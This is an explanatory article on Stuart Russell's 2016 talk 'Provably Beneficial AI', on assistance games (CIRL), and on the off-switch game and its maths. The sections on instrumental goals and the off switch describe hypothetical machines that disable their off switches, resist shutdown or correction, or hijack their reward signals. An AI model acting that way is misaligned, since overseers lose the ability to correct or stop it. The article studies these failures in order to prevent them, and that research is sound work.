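# Stuart Russell's talk "Provably Beneficial AI" at New York University's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence conference, October 2016

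## The conference, the talk and the problem it addressed

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the talk "Provably Beneficial AI" on 15 October 2016 at a New York University (NYU) conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. His abstract called for a "fundamental reorientation" of AI. Researchers in the field built machines to pursue whatever objective their designers supplied. Russell proposed instead a machine that serves human values but starts out unsure what they are. He hoped to back this proposal with theorems showing that, under stated assumptions, people are better off with such a machine than without it.

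### The conference

NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and its Center for Bioethics ran the conference on 14 and 15 October. The philosophers Ned Block and David Chalmers and the bioethicist S. Matthew Liao organised it. Their conference page, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, grouped ethical questions by time frame: privacy and bias in existing systems, safety and responsibility in the autonomous vehicles and weapons of the near future, and, further out, the moral status of machines with human-level intelligence. Russell's talk addressed another question listed there, how best to design AI that aligns with human values.

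According to NYU's programme, Russell opened the Saturday morning session, "Artificial Intelligence and Human Values", which Chalmers chaired. Four more talks followed before lunch, the first by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that works on the safety of advanced AI. A Friday session on a similar theme, "Building Morality into Machines", listed Stephen Wolfram, Francesca Rossi and Peter Railton as speakers, but not Russell.

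Liao later edited a book, also titled *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Much of its content derived from the conference, according to Symons (2025) in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence: A Binary Approach* (2020), appeared four years after the talk under a different title, so it is a poor guide to what he said there. But in its abstract he defends "provably beneficial AI" by name, on the premise that there is very little chance that humans can specify their objectives completely and correctly.

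### The evidence for what Russell said

Wolfram posted a transcript of his own conference talk, *A Short Talk on AI Ethics* (2016), within days. Russell appears never to have published one. Two accounts from that month, John Horgan's column *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?* in Scientific American and Conn (2016), in *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence*, quote or describe several other speakers and leave Russell out. There is a video of the whole Saturday session. The web page for the next talk, Yudkowsky's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, directs viewers to a point 37 minutes in, which means that Russell had about half an hour, allowing for introductions and questions. (That page dates Yudkowsky's talk to 14 October. The programme has the session on the 15th, and the programme is the better witness.)

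In his three-sentence abstract, Russell promised to discuss the need to reorient AI towards provably beneficial systems, consider the arguments of those who dispute the need, and describe the technical challenges and "some promising initial results". He had already given a talk in Berkeley on 27 May 2016 with the same abstract, word for word, as the series page, MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*, shows. That talk opened a series hosted by MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and its slides survive as Russell's *AI: The Story So Far*. A second set of slides, Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI*, has the same title as the NYU talk but comes from a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The schedule in Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists that talk on 6 January 2017.

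The October talk therefore came between two sets of slides that largely agree, often word for word. It very probably included whatever is in both sets, but it is unclear whether it included material found in only one.

| Matter | May 2016 slides | January 2017 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives come from outside; Wiener and King Midas | Yes | Yes |
| Self-preservation and resources as instrumental goals | Yes | Yes |
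| "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" | Similar wording, only in reply to an objection | Also under instrumental goals and the off switch |
| The three ideas | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| The off-switch result | As an informal argument | As a theorem |
| Alan Turing's 1951 warning, quoted | No | Yes |
| What "provably beneficial" means | The phrase alone | A plan with three steps |

Russell also wrote an essay with nearly the same title, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its bibliography lists a paper on the off switch as submitted to AAAI-17, an AI conference in early 2017, so he was probably finishing the essay around the time of the talk. The essay is good evidence of what the terse lines on the slides mean, but not of what he told the NYU audience.

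### An objective from outside

Both sets of slides begin with the premise that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, because they will take more information into account and look further into the future. Russell put an asterisk on "better", and his whole argument depends on that word, because a decision can only be good or bad relative to some objective. AI as a discipline offered little guidance on where that objective should come from.

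In the essay, Russell describes the view that had come to dominate the field, in which an intelligent machine is a rational agent that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve its objective as fully as it can. Designers write the objective down as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Russell often writes "utility", which here means the same as "reward". This works well in backgammon, where the reward is zero for every position until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192, depending on who won, how, and at what stake. The rules of the game settle the objective, which includes everything that matters to the players' score.

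Outside games, nobody has such a rule book. Yet both sets of slides list five disciplines that take the reward function as given: AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory. They study how to reach an objective but offer far less guidance on whether it is the right one. A machine built this way has a fixed objective, meaning that it treats the reward function it was given as certainly correct. It therefore does not allow for the possibility that its designers left out something they care about.

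Russell illustrates the danger with King Midas, who in the Greek legend asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and found that his food did too. Midas specified his wish carelessly, and the power that granted it made no allowance for what he had obviously meant. Both sets of slides also quote Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In a 1960 article on the consequences of automation, Wiener warned people to make sure that the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

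The legend also shows why greater intelligence does not fix a faulty objective. As Russell points out at the end of the essay, being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. A machine with a faulty objective does little harm if it is too weak to achieve much, but a very capable one finds ways of scoring highly that its designers never thought of. An omission from the reward function is likely to matter most in these cases.

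### Why a machine would resist correction

Wiener's worry was specifically about a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively". If people can stop a machine and correct its objective, a mistake in that objective may do little harm. Midas was in trouble because he could not take back his wish. Russell therefore also has to show that a capable machine with a fixed objective would be hard to stop.

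That step concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any final goal. Both sets of slides list two, staying in existence and acquiring more resources. In the essay, Russell credits the point about self-preservation to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro and distinguishes it from a survival instinct. His example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid death only because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

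To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the robot has a 0.9 chance of delivering the coffee if left running, and a 0.1 chance of being switched off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If it first disables the switch, the chance rises to 0.9, minus any reduction caused by the detour. Disabling the switch is the better plan whenever that reduction is below 0.09. The calculation doesn't involve fear or the person's reason for switching the robot off. Even if the robot was about to run over the cat, that wouldn't change the result, because the reward function doesn't include the cat.

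The claim in the slides that this holds for "any" primary goal is a little too strong, since a machine whose goal was to be off would be an exception. The argument also assumes that the machine can foresee someone using the switch and can act to prevent it. It is a deduction about ideal agents, and neither set of slides includes an experiment to support it. The argument still establishes that a machine with a fixed objective and enough competence has an incentive to resist correction, even without malice or special programming.

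Neither instrumental goal is harmful on its own. If a machine has the right objective, keeping itself running and well supplied makes it reliable. On Russell's May 2016 slides, the trouble comes "with value misalignment", when the machine pursues something different from what people want. People then need to stop the machine, but its instrumental goals make that difficult. Both sets of slides follow this with the line in which HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, politely refuses an astronaut's order.

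Russell's January 2017 slides add a passage from a 1951 radio talk by Turing. Turing said that even if we could keep intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would still feel greatly humbled. In the essay, Russell replies that relying on the off switch is a mistake, for the reason just given. The passage is not in the May slides, but he may have used it at NYU.

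### The three ideas

One response would be to keep the fixed objective and hem the machine in. Slides for a workshop talk two days before the January conference, Russell's *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), list restricted systems and constraints on a smart system as possible routes to good AI, next to value alignment, which means making what the machine pursues agree with what people want. Russell doubts the first two in the essay. Nobody has yet built a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, he observes, and writing restrictions for a superintelligent machine would be like writing tax law without loopholes for superintelligent tax evaders. He prefers to change the objective itself, and both sets of slides state how in three "simple ideas":

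1. The robot has a single objective, to realise human values as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the robot is uncertain what those values are.
3. Human behaviour is the best source of information about them.

The first idea brings back a fixed objective in one sense, because the robot always aims at what people value. But that aim leaves open what those values are, much as a new assistant can be fully committed to a client's interests before learning what they are. In the essay, Russell adds that the machine has no purpose of its own and no innate desire to protect itself.

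Russell calls the second idea crucial, and it departs furthest from standard practice. The coffee robot treated a person reaching for its off switch merely as an obstacle, but a robot that is unsure what people want has to treat this as evidence, since the person probably knows something about the situation that the robot does not. The off-switch result, which the January slides present as a theorem, expresses this reasoning mathematically. Russell expects that the machine may never be completely certain what people want.

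The third idea is that the robot can learn people's values from their behaviour. People cannot write their values down in full, but they do act on them. Both sets of slides name two methods of using this evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine works out a reward function from behaviour, and in a cooperative version the person also has reason to teach the machine. This idea is the most open to objection of the three, because people often act against their own values. Russell recognised this problem, and both sets of slides describe humans as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent" and weak-willed, among other things.

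### What "provably beneficial" means

In May 2016 Russell called his proposal "Provably* beneficial* AI", but his slides did not define the starred words. Only the January 2017 slides explain the phrase, so it is unclear whether the NYU audience in October heard the following plan.

Russell's approach starts by defining a formal problem, F, and assuming that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. The robot is then "an F-solver, not just 'AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's). The next step is to prove that the human is better off with the robot, and the last is to move the theoretical framework gradually towards reality.

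The outcome depends mostly on the choice of F. If F is the right problem, a more competent machine is better for people because it comes closer to the perfect solver that the theorem assumes, whereas in the Midas story competence makes things worse. Researchers would then have to find a problem whose solutions, whatever they turn out to be, are good for people. They would no longer have to predict what a superintelligent machine will do move by move, which Russell thinks is impossible.

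"Better off" also has a definite sense. In the essay Russell calls a robot provably beneficial if the human's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, regardless of what the human's actual reward function is. Write θ for that reward function. The theorem then has to show that, for every θ the model allows,

expected reward under θ with the robot > expected reward under θ without it.

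The guarantee must hold "for every θ" because the designers do not know θ, and a guarantee that held only for people with certain preferences would be of little use. "Expected" means that the guarantee concerns an average over what might happen, so a provably beneficial robot can still do harm on a particular occasion.

Russell claimed such a result only for simple cases, including the off switch, and under assumptions he called "reasonable (if not strictly true)". The main difficulty is therefore in the last step of the plan. A proof about F applies to a kitchen or a power grid only if F describes the people and machines there accurately enough, and a machine that solved the wrong F perfectly would repeat Midas's problem. Russell was still working under the same title in February 2025, when he spoke at Oxford. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he argued that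 such mathematical guarantees can be derived and "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI.

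## Learning what people want from what they do

Russell's third idea depends on inferring people's values from their behaviour. The methods given in both sets of slides are inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and its cooperative version (CIRL).

### From behaviour to a reward function

IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well under it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998 and published algorithms for it with Andrew Ng in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn and to supply reward functions for machines that must act successfully in a particular domain. Engineers now use the method to predict trajectories and guide self-driving vehicles.

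Both sets of slides call the inferred function a "succinct explanation" of what the other agent is doing. A recording of a driver's movements on one road is little help on another, but a reward function that weighs speed against the risk of a collision applies to both.

An IRL program also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people act on their reward function. The simplest model has them always choosing the best action. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, lets them make mistakes but makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

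P(action | θ) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under θ)

Here θ is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is zero, the person acts at random, so watching them reveals nothing about θ. After observing an action, the program uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of every θ that made the action likely and lower the rest.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, identified two flaws in having a robot watch people, infer their reward function and act on it. First, a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they value coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot aim to maximise the human's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is doing the task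 efficiently, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. They don't stop to show where the spare supplies are or explain what to do if the pot is left on the hotplate, and a robot that only watches can't ask what the button with the steam symbol is for.

### A game with a shared reward

CIRL turns the lesson into a game with two players, a human and a robot. Chance first picks a starting state of the world and a value of θ. The human sees θ. The robot knows only how probable each θ was beforehand. At every step, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other chose. Both then receive the same reward,

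R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R, and θ. Later papers usually call this an assistance game.

Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching the robot more about θ, which helps it earn more reward for both of them. The robot gains by asking, since the answer may change what it ought to do. Designers don't have to program in teaching or asking as separate goals. Both sets of slides list these two incentives. In May 2016 Russell wrote that the human knows the value function, but by January 2017 he had put "knows" in quotation marks and added that the human "usually acts according to it".

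In such a game, what the robot can learn from an action depends on what the human would have done with a different goal. In the notation of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the change in the robot's beliefs depends on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action. A cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this. The human wants either soup or a sandwich and cannot tell the robot which. If they want soup, they start with the tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing for a turn. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup.

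In the January slides, but not the May ones, Russell applies the same reasoning to reward signals. A machine that receives its rewards from its surroundings has an incentive to hijack whatever generates them, which researchers call wireheading. Russell answers that the signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward, rather than the reward itself, so a robot that hijacked the mechanism would only lose information. It is unclear whether he made this point at NYU.

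### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that behaving efficiently can be the wrong way to teach a robot. The example is in their paper but not on either set of slides. The human makes two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start.

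If θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, two staples are worth 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. A human who ignores the robot therefore makes two staples. A robot that expects this concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, which suggests a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

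| Human makes | Worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10 from the robot's work. For which values of θ is this worthwhile? Making one of each always leads to a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Making two staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore at least as good when

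92(1− θ) ≤ 51, that is, θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

The same comparison with paperclips gives 92θ ≤ 51, or θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between these limits the human should make one of each, whereas a human acting in isolation would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its responses once it expects the human to act this way. If the human makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 41/92, so making 90 staples is still its best choice. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 on average. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium.

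The example proves that the efficient demonstration is not always the best one, but the gain is small. Teaching raises the average total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the human's choice in only about one case in nine.

Asking could be worth much more. With no demonstration and no answer about θ, the robot would make 50 of each item, worth 50. If it could ask for θ directly, it could make 90 of the preferred item whenever θ was below 4/9 or above 5/9, and the average value would rise to about 67.8. A question would be worth asking as long as asking it reduced the value by less than about 17.8.

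Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the human steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to find its own way from a random position. Rewards depended on 3 or 10 features of the grid, and the researchers drew 500 reward functions at random. In an "expert" demonstration, the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there. In a teaching demonstration, the human accepted a lower reward to show the robot more of the grid, for instance by visiting two good areas instead of one. Teaching demonstrations produced better results on all three measures: how much reward the robot missed, how far its inferred rewards were from the true ones, and how much the behaviour implied by the inferred rewards differed from that implied by the true ones. The May slides include a picture comparing the two kinds of demonstration.

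The "human" in the simulation was an algorithm that took account of how the robot learned. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of teaching if people teach like this, but it didn't test whether they do. Malik and colleagues later ran a pilot study with real people, which they called very preliminary, and found some encouraging signs. In their simulations, the human and robot prepared the right recipe more than 90% of the time when the human taught, about 70% when the human didn't teach but was otherwise rational, and about 40% when the human didn't teach and made mistakes.

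### How much behaviour can reveal

A man who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what he likes. He may also hate coffee and be consistently bad at avoiding it, or care about nothing and drink it out of habit. All three explanations fit his behaviour perfectly.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this puzzle into a theorem. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

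Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little to the description, so the coffee-hater is about as simple an explanation as the coffee-lover, and the man of pure habit is among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than these degenerate ones. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. They see "no reason for despair", because people constantly judge each other's preferences and often agree, which means people must already share such assumptions.

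This result doesn't refute CIRL, which assumes from the start that the human acts more or less sensibly on θ. But designers still face a version of the difficulty Russell set out to avoid. Instead of writing down what people want, they have to write down how people act on what they want, and they can get that wrong too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much error the three most common behavioural models tolerate. The model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error in its description of them. Boltzmann rationality and a related model tolerate several kinds, but all three fail if the program is even slightly wrong about how the person discounts the future or how actions change the world. In the worst case, an error of this kind, however small, can put the inferred reward function at least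 half the maximum possible distance from the true one. Someone who never goes to the dentist may not care about their teeth, or may care but give little weight to the future, and a program that misjudges their patience will misjudge their values. The results don't show how often inference goes wrong in practice, but Skalse and Abate advise using IRL cautiously and checking what it has learned. They also found that a reward function inferred in one environment may not lead to good behaviour in another, which undermines one of the main reasons for inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour.

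In May 2016 Russell listed human failings on the same slide as his grounds for optimism, and in January 2017 he gave the failings their own slide, "Reasons for working hard". One ground for optimism was the vast amount of evidence about human behaviour and about "human attitudes towards that behavior". The other was that companies have strong incentives to solve the problem, because even machines of modest intelligence need to respect people's values if they are to work around people. The January slides illustrate the second point with an invented headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner.

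More evidence doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because their observer already has all the behaviour there is. Attitudes are more promising. If the man complains every day about the coffee he has just drunk, that counts against the idea that he likes it. But complaining is also behaviour, and a robot can learn from it only if someone has assumed that complaints tend to be sincere. That is a fairly modest assumption, and Russell's programme probably has to rest on assumptions of this kind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another assumption common in earlier work, that a person's way of acting stays the same over time, which doesn't fit people who are still finding out what they like.

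### Assistance games since 2016

Early work tested small cooking problems. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues simulated a game with four recipes and a human who made occasional mistakes. Human and robot cooked the right meal 97% of the time when the human taught and the robot expected to be taught, against 46% with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic human, the figures fell to 29% and 24%, close to chance. Fisac and colleagues also point out that a game can have more than one equilibrium. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or, if both players expect it, "fetch the red one". The theory doesn't determine which convention a robot and a stranger will adopt.

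The other obstacle was computation, because with the standard method the number of options to consider at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible goals. Malik and colleagues removed that growth by calculating the human's best action directly, which cut the computing time for a three-recipe game from 395 seconds to 0.11.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, made the jump to realistic numbers of goals. Its assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 possible designs. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. When the person breaks a block because the assistant has built a wall too high, the assistant works out the right height and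 removes the other extra blocks.

The assistant cut the number of building actions a simulated human needed from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human helper cut it only to 241. Sixteen people then tried both assistants and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale. The new assistant averaged 3.1 and the imitator 1.7, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of human behaviour for training the assistant. Models that treated people as rational or nearly rational produced the worst assistants, and the best ones combined planning with imitation of real players. This supports the worry about behavioural models, but also suggests that a small amount of data can help, since the real players were just five people recorded over 18 sessions.

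For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues only sketched how an assistance game might work. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues have since built a version that decides when to ask the user a question (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). Their program lists what the user might mean, simulates the answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask for clarification, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. This is evidence that the incentive to ask works in practice, but other language models played the users, so the results don't yet show that it works with people.

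OpenAI takes a related position in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has models serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. Russell's slides give the leading role to behaviour in general, which includes giving instructions. Both treat what a person says as evidence of what they want, not as a final objective. Unlike the Model Spec, which is guidance in prose, CIRL is a mathematical game whose solutions researchers can calculate.

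*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train an assistant without inferring the person's goal. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a text or program, which leaves the person free to make the important decisions. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but an assistant that ignores goals cannot tell when a predictable next step is a mistake.

Russell's plan for proofs assumed a robot that solves its formal problem "arbitrarily well". *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, shows how far that is possible when a human and a robot play repeatedly and must learn how the other behaves. Its algorithms run in reasonable time and, over many rounds, earn on average at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. No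 efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every such game unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

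## Why an uncertain robot would allow itself to be switched off

In the smallest assistance game, the robot has one plan, and the human can either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Russell used this "off-switch game" to argue that a robot unsure of its objective would not disable its off switch.

Russell argued informally on his May 2016 slides that the human will switch the robot off only if that leads to a better outcome for her, "so it's in the robot's interest to allow it". Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also at Berkeley, presented a mathematical analysis on 8 June in the same colloquium series, and his abstract in MIRI's programme lists the main results. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-authored, followed in November. The theorem on Russell's January 2017 slides therefore already had a proof when he spoke at NYU in October, but it is unclear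 how much of it he presented there.

### The game and the theorem

The robot's plan has a value U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values, and the robot aims to do whatever is best for her. Switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot moves first. It can switch itself off, act at once (which in this model includes disabling the switch), or defer, which means telling her the plan and waiting for her decision.

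| Robot's move | Value if the human would switch it off | Value if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. In a standard decision problem, the robot would behave the same if it ignored the probabilities and treated the plan as worth exactly 4. According to Russell's January slides, AI researchers had long been interested in uncertainty but had largely ignored uncertainty about objectives, because it makes no difference unless the robot can learn more about the objective before acting.

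The human's decision gives the robot that chance. If she always judges correctly, she stops the plan when it is worth −20 and allows it when it is worth +10. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice as much as acting.

For the general case, let π(U) be the probability that she allows a plan of value U. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is an average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the better alternative. A rational human allows the plan if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so deferring always yields the larger of U and 0. That number is never less than U, so its average is at least E[U]. It is also never less than 0, so its average is at least 0. Δ therefore cannot be negative. If the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, both inequalities are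 strict and deferring is the only best move.

The incentive, Δ, is the smaller of the expected harm that the human prevents and the expected benefit that she lets through. In the example these are 0.2 × 20 = 4 and 0.8 × 10 = 8, so Δ is 4. The human gets U if the plan is good and 0 if it is bad, so she is never worse off than with the robot switched off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to a theorem about the value of information, which shows that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. A robot that is almost sure its plan is good still gains by deferring, but only slightly. If the chance of −20 were one in a thousand, acting would be worth 9.97 and deferring 9.99.

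The robot defers because the human's choice depends on U, not because it values obedience for its own sake. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch during a good plan as during a bad one, waiting would be worth 4 times the chance of no strike, which is never more than the value of acting at once.

### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose that the human judges correctly only with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

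0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4.

This is more than 4, the value of acting, only if q is above 2/3.

People may be better at allowing good plans than at stopping bad ones, or the reverse. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the value of deferring for any set of beliefs and any pattern of human error. If g is the probability that the human allows a good plan and b the probability that she stops a bad one, deferring in the example is worth 8g − 4(1 − b), and the robot should defer if 2g + b is above 2. The robot should therefore defer to a human who allows every good plan even if she catches only a few of the bad ones, but it gains nothing by deferring to one who stops every bad plan and also blocks half the good ones. Excessive caution does more damage here because the robot's plans are usually good.

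A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gets 10 from acting and 10q from deferring to a human who judges correctly with probability q. It therefore prefers to act if she ever makes mistakes, and is indifferent if she never does. If it is certain that the plan is bad, it would rather switch itself off than risk her approving the plan by mistake. Hadfield-Menell's June abstract describes such a robot as either useless or not "corrigible", the field's word for a machine that accepts correction, including shutdown.

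A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

To study the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors, they gave the robot a bell-shaped (normal) belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², and used Boltzmann rationality to model the human's mistakes. The incentive then becomes

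Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(override),

where π′(U) is how steeply her chance of approval rises with U, and P(override) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and her decisions follow U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it worse at choosing what to propose. The paper considers a designer who sells robots to customers with different preferences, each of whom gives the robot a noisy indication of what they want. The robots are most useful if their uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions available, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect oversight to become harder to secure as machines face more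 complex decisions.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a learning step that the original game leaves out. The human first sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot estimates her preferences from the list and then acts, does nothing or defers to her. If she is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty about her preferences never defers, while an uncertain one may or may not, depending on the game's parameters.

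Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Three methods estimated how uncertain the robot should be, and a fourth produced only a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network does. With the fourth method, the robot never deferred. Their theorem already implies this, so the simulations illustrate the result more than they test it. The advice to model uncertainty is still useful in practice, because a system can be wrong about people's preferences without representing any doubt about them. The other three methods led to similar decisions, which suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough.

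Consulting the human can also reduce the payoff. If it does so by c in the worked example, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 8 − c, and the robot should act alone once c is above 4. In the signalling game, a robot without uncertainty never defers if consulting reduces the payoff at all, even when the human is rational.

### Making a machine indifferent to shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues had instead started with a given reward function and looked for a way to change it so that the machine would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

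One way to make the machine indifferent to shutdown is to compensate it with the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. In the worked example, shutting down would give the robot a reward of 4, the same as acting, so it would have nothing to gain by resisting.

This method is fragile because a small advantage on either side breaks the tie. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine can take a route that avoids its off switch. The machine stays within reach of the switch if the detour is slightly worse for it, but avoids the switch if the detour brings a slight gain, perhaps because it can use the switch's parts for something else. Designers could compensate for the detour as well, but a machine kept exactly indifferent often has no definite preference about what to do.

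Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to keep the switch, which is an improvement, but that reason lasts only as long as the robot expects to learn something from the human's decision. Compensating the robot for being switched off doesn't depend on the human knowing better or on the robot having the right objective. Wängberg and colleagues list two cruder alternatives: preventing the robot from learning that shutdown is possible, and making it prefer shutdown, so that it turns itself off as soon as it can do damage.

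### Fully updated deference

*The Off-Switch Game* ends with an important limitation: the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the robot's access to other information as a third factor in whether it defers, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human.

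MIRI developed this into a general objection in its article *Problem of fully updated deference*. The objection is that if designers tell an AI to accept shutdown because they know something about its true objective that it doesn't, the AI would do even better to observe them until it has learned what they know. Once it has "fully updated", it no longer has a reason to defer.

If the AI has learned people's values correctly, this may not matter. A robot that knows its plan is worth +10 is right to go ahead, and a person who tries to stop it is making a mistake. The danger is a robot that has finished learning and is still wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite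 colour and is uncertain only about the colour. People could answer its questions about colours for years without giving it any reason to doubt that it should make paperclips.

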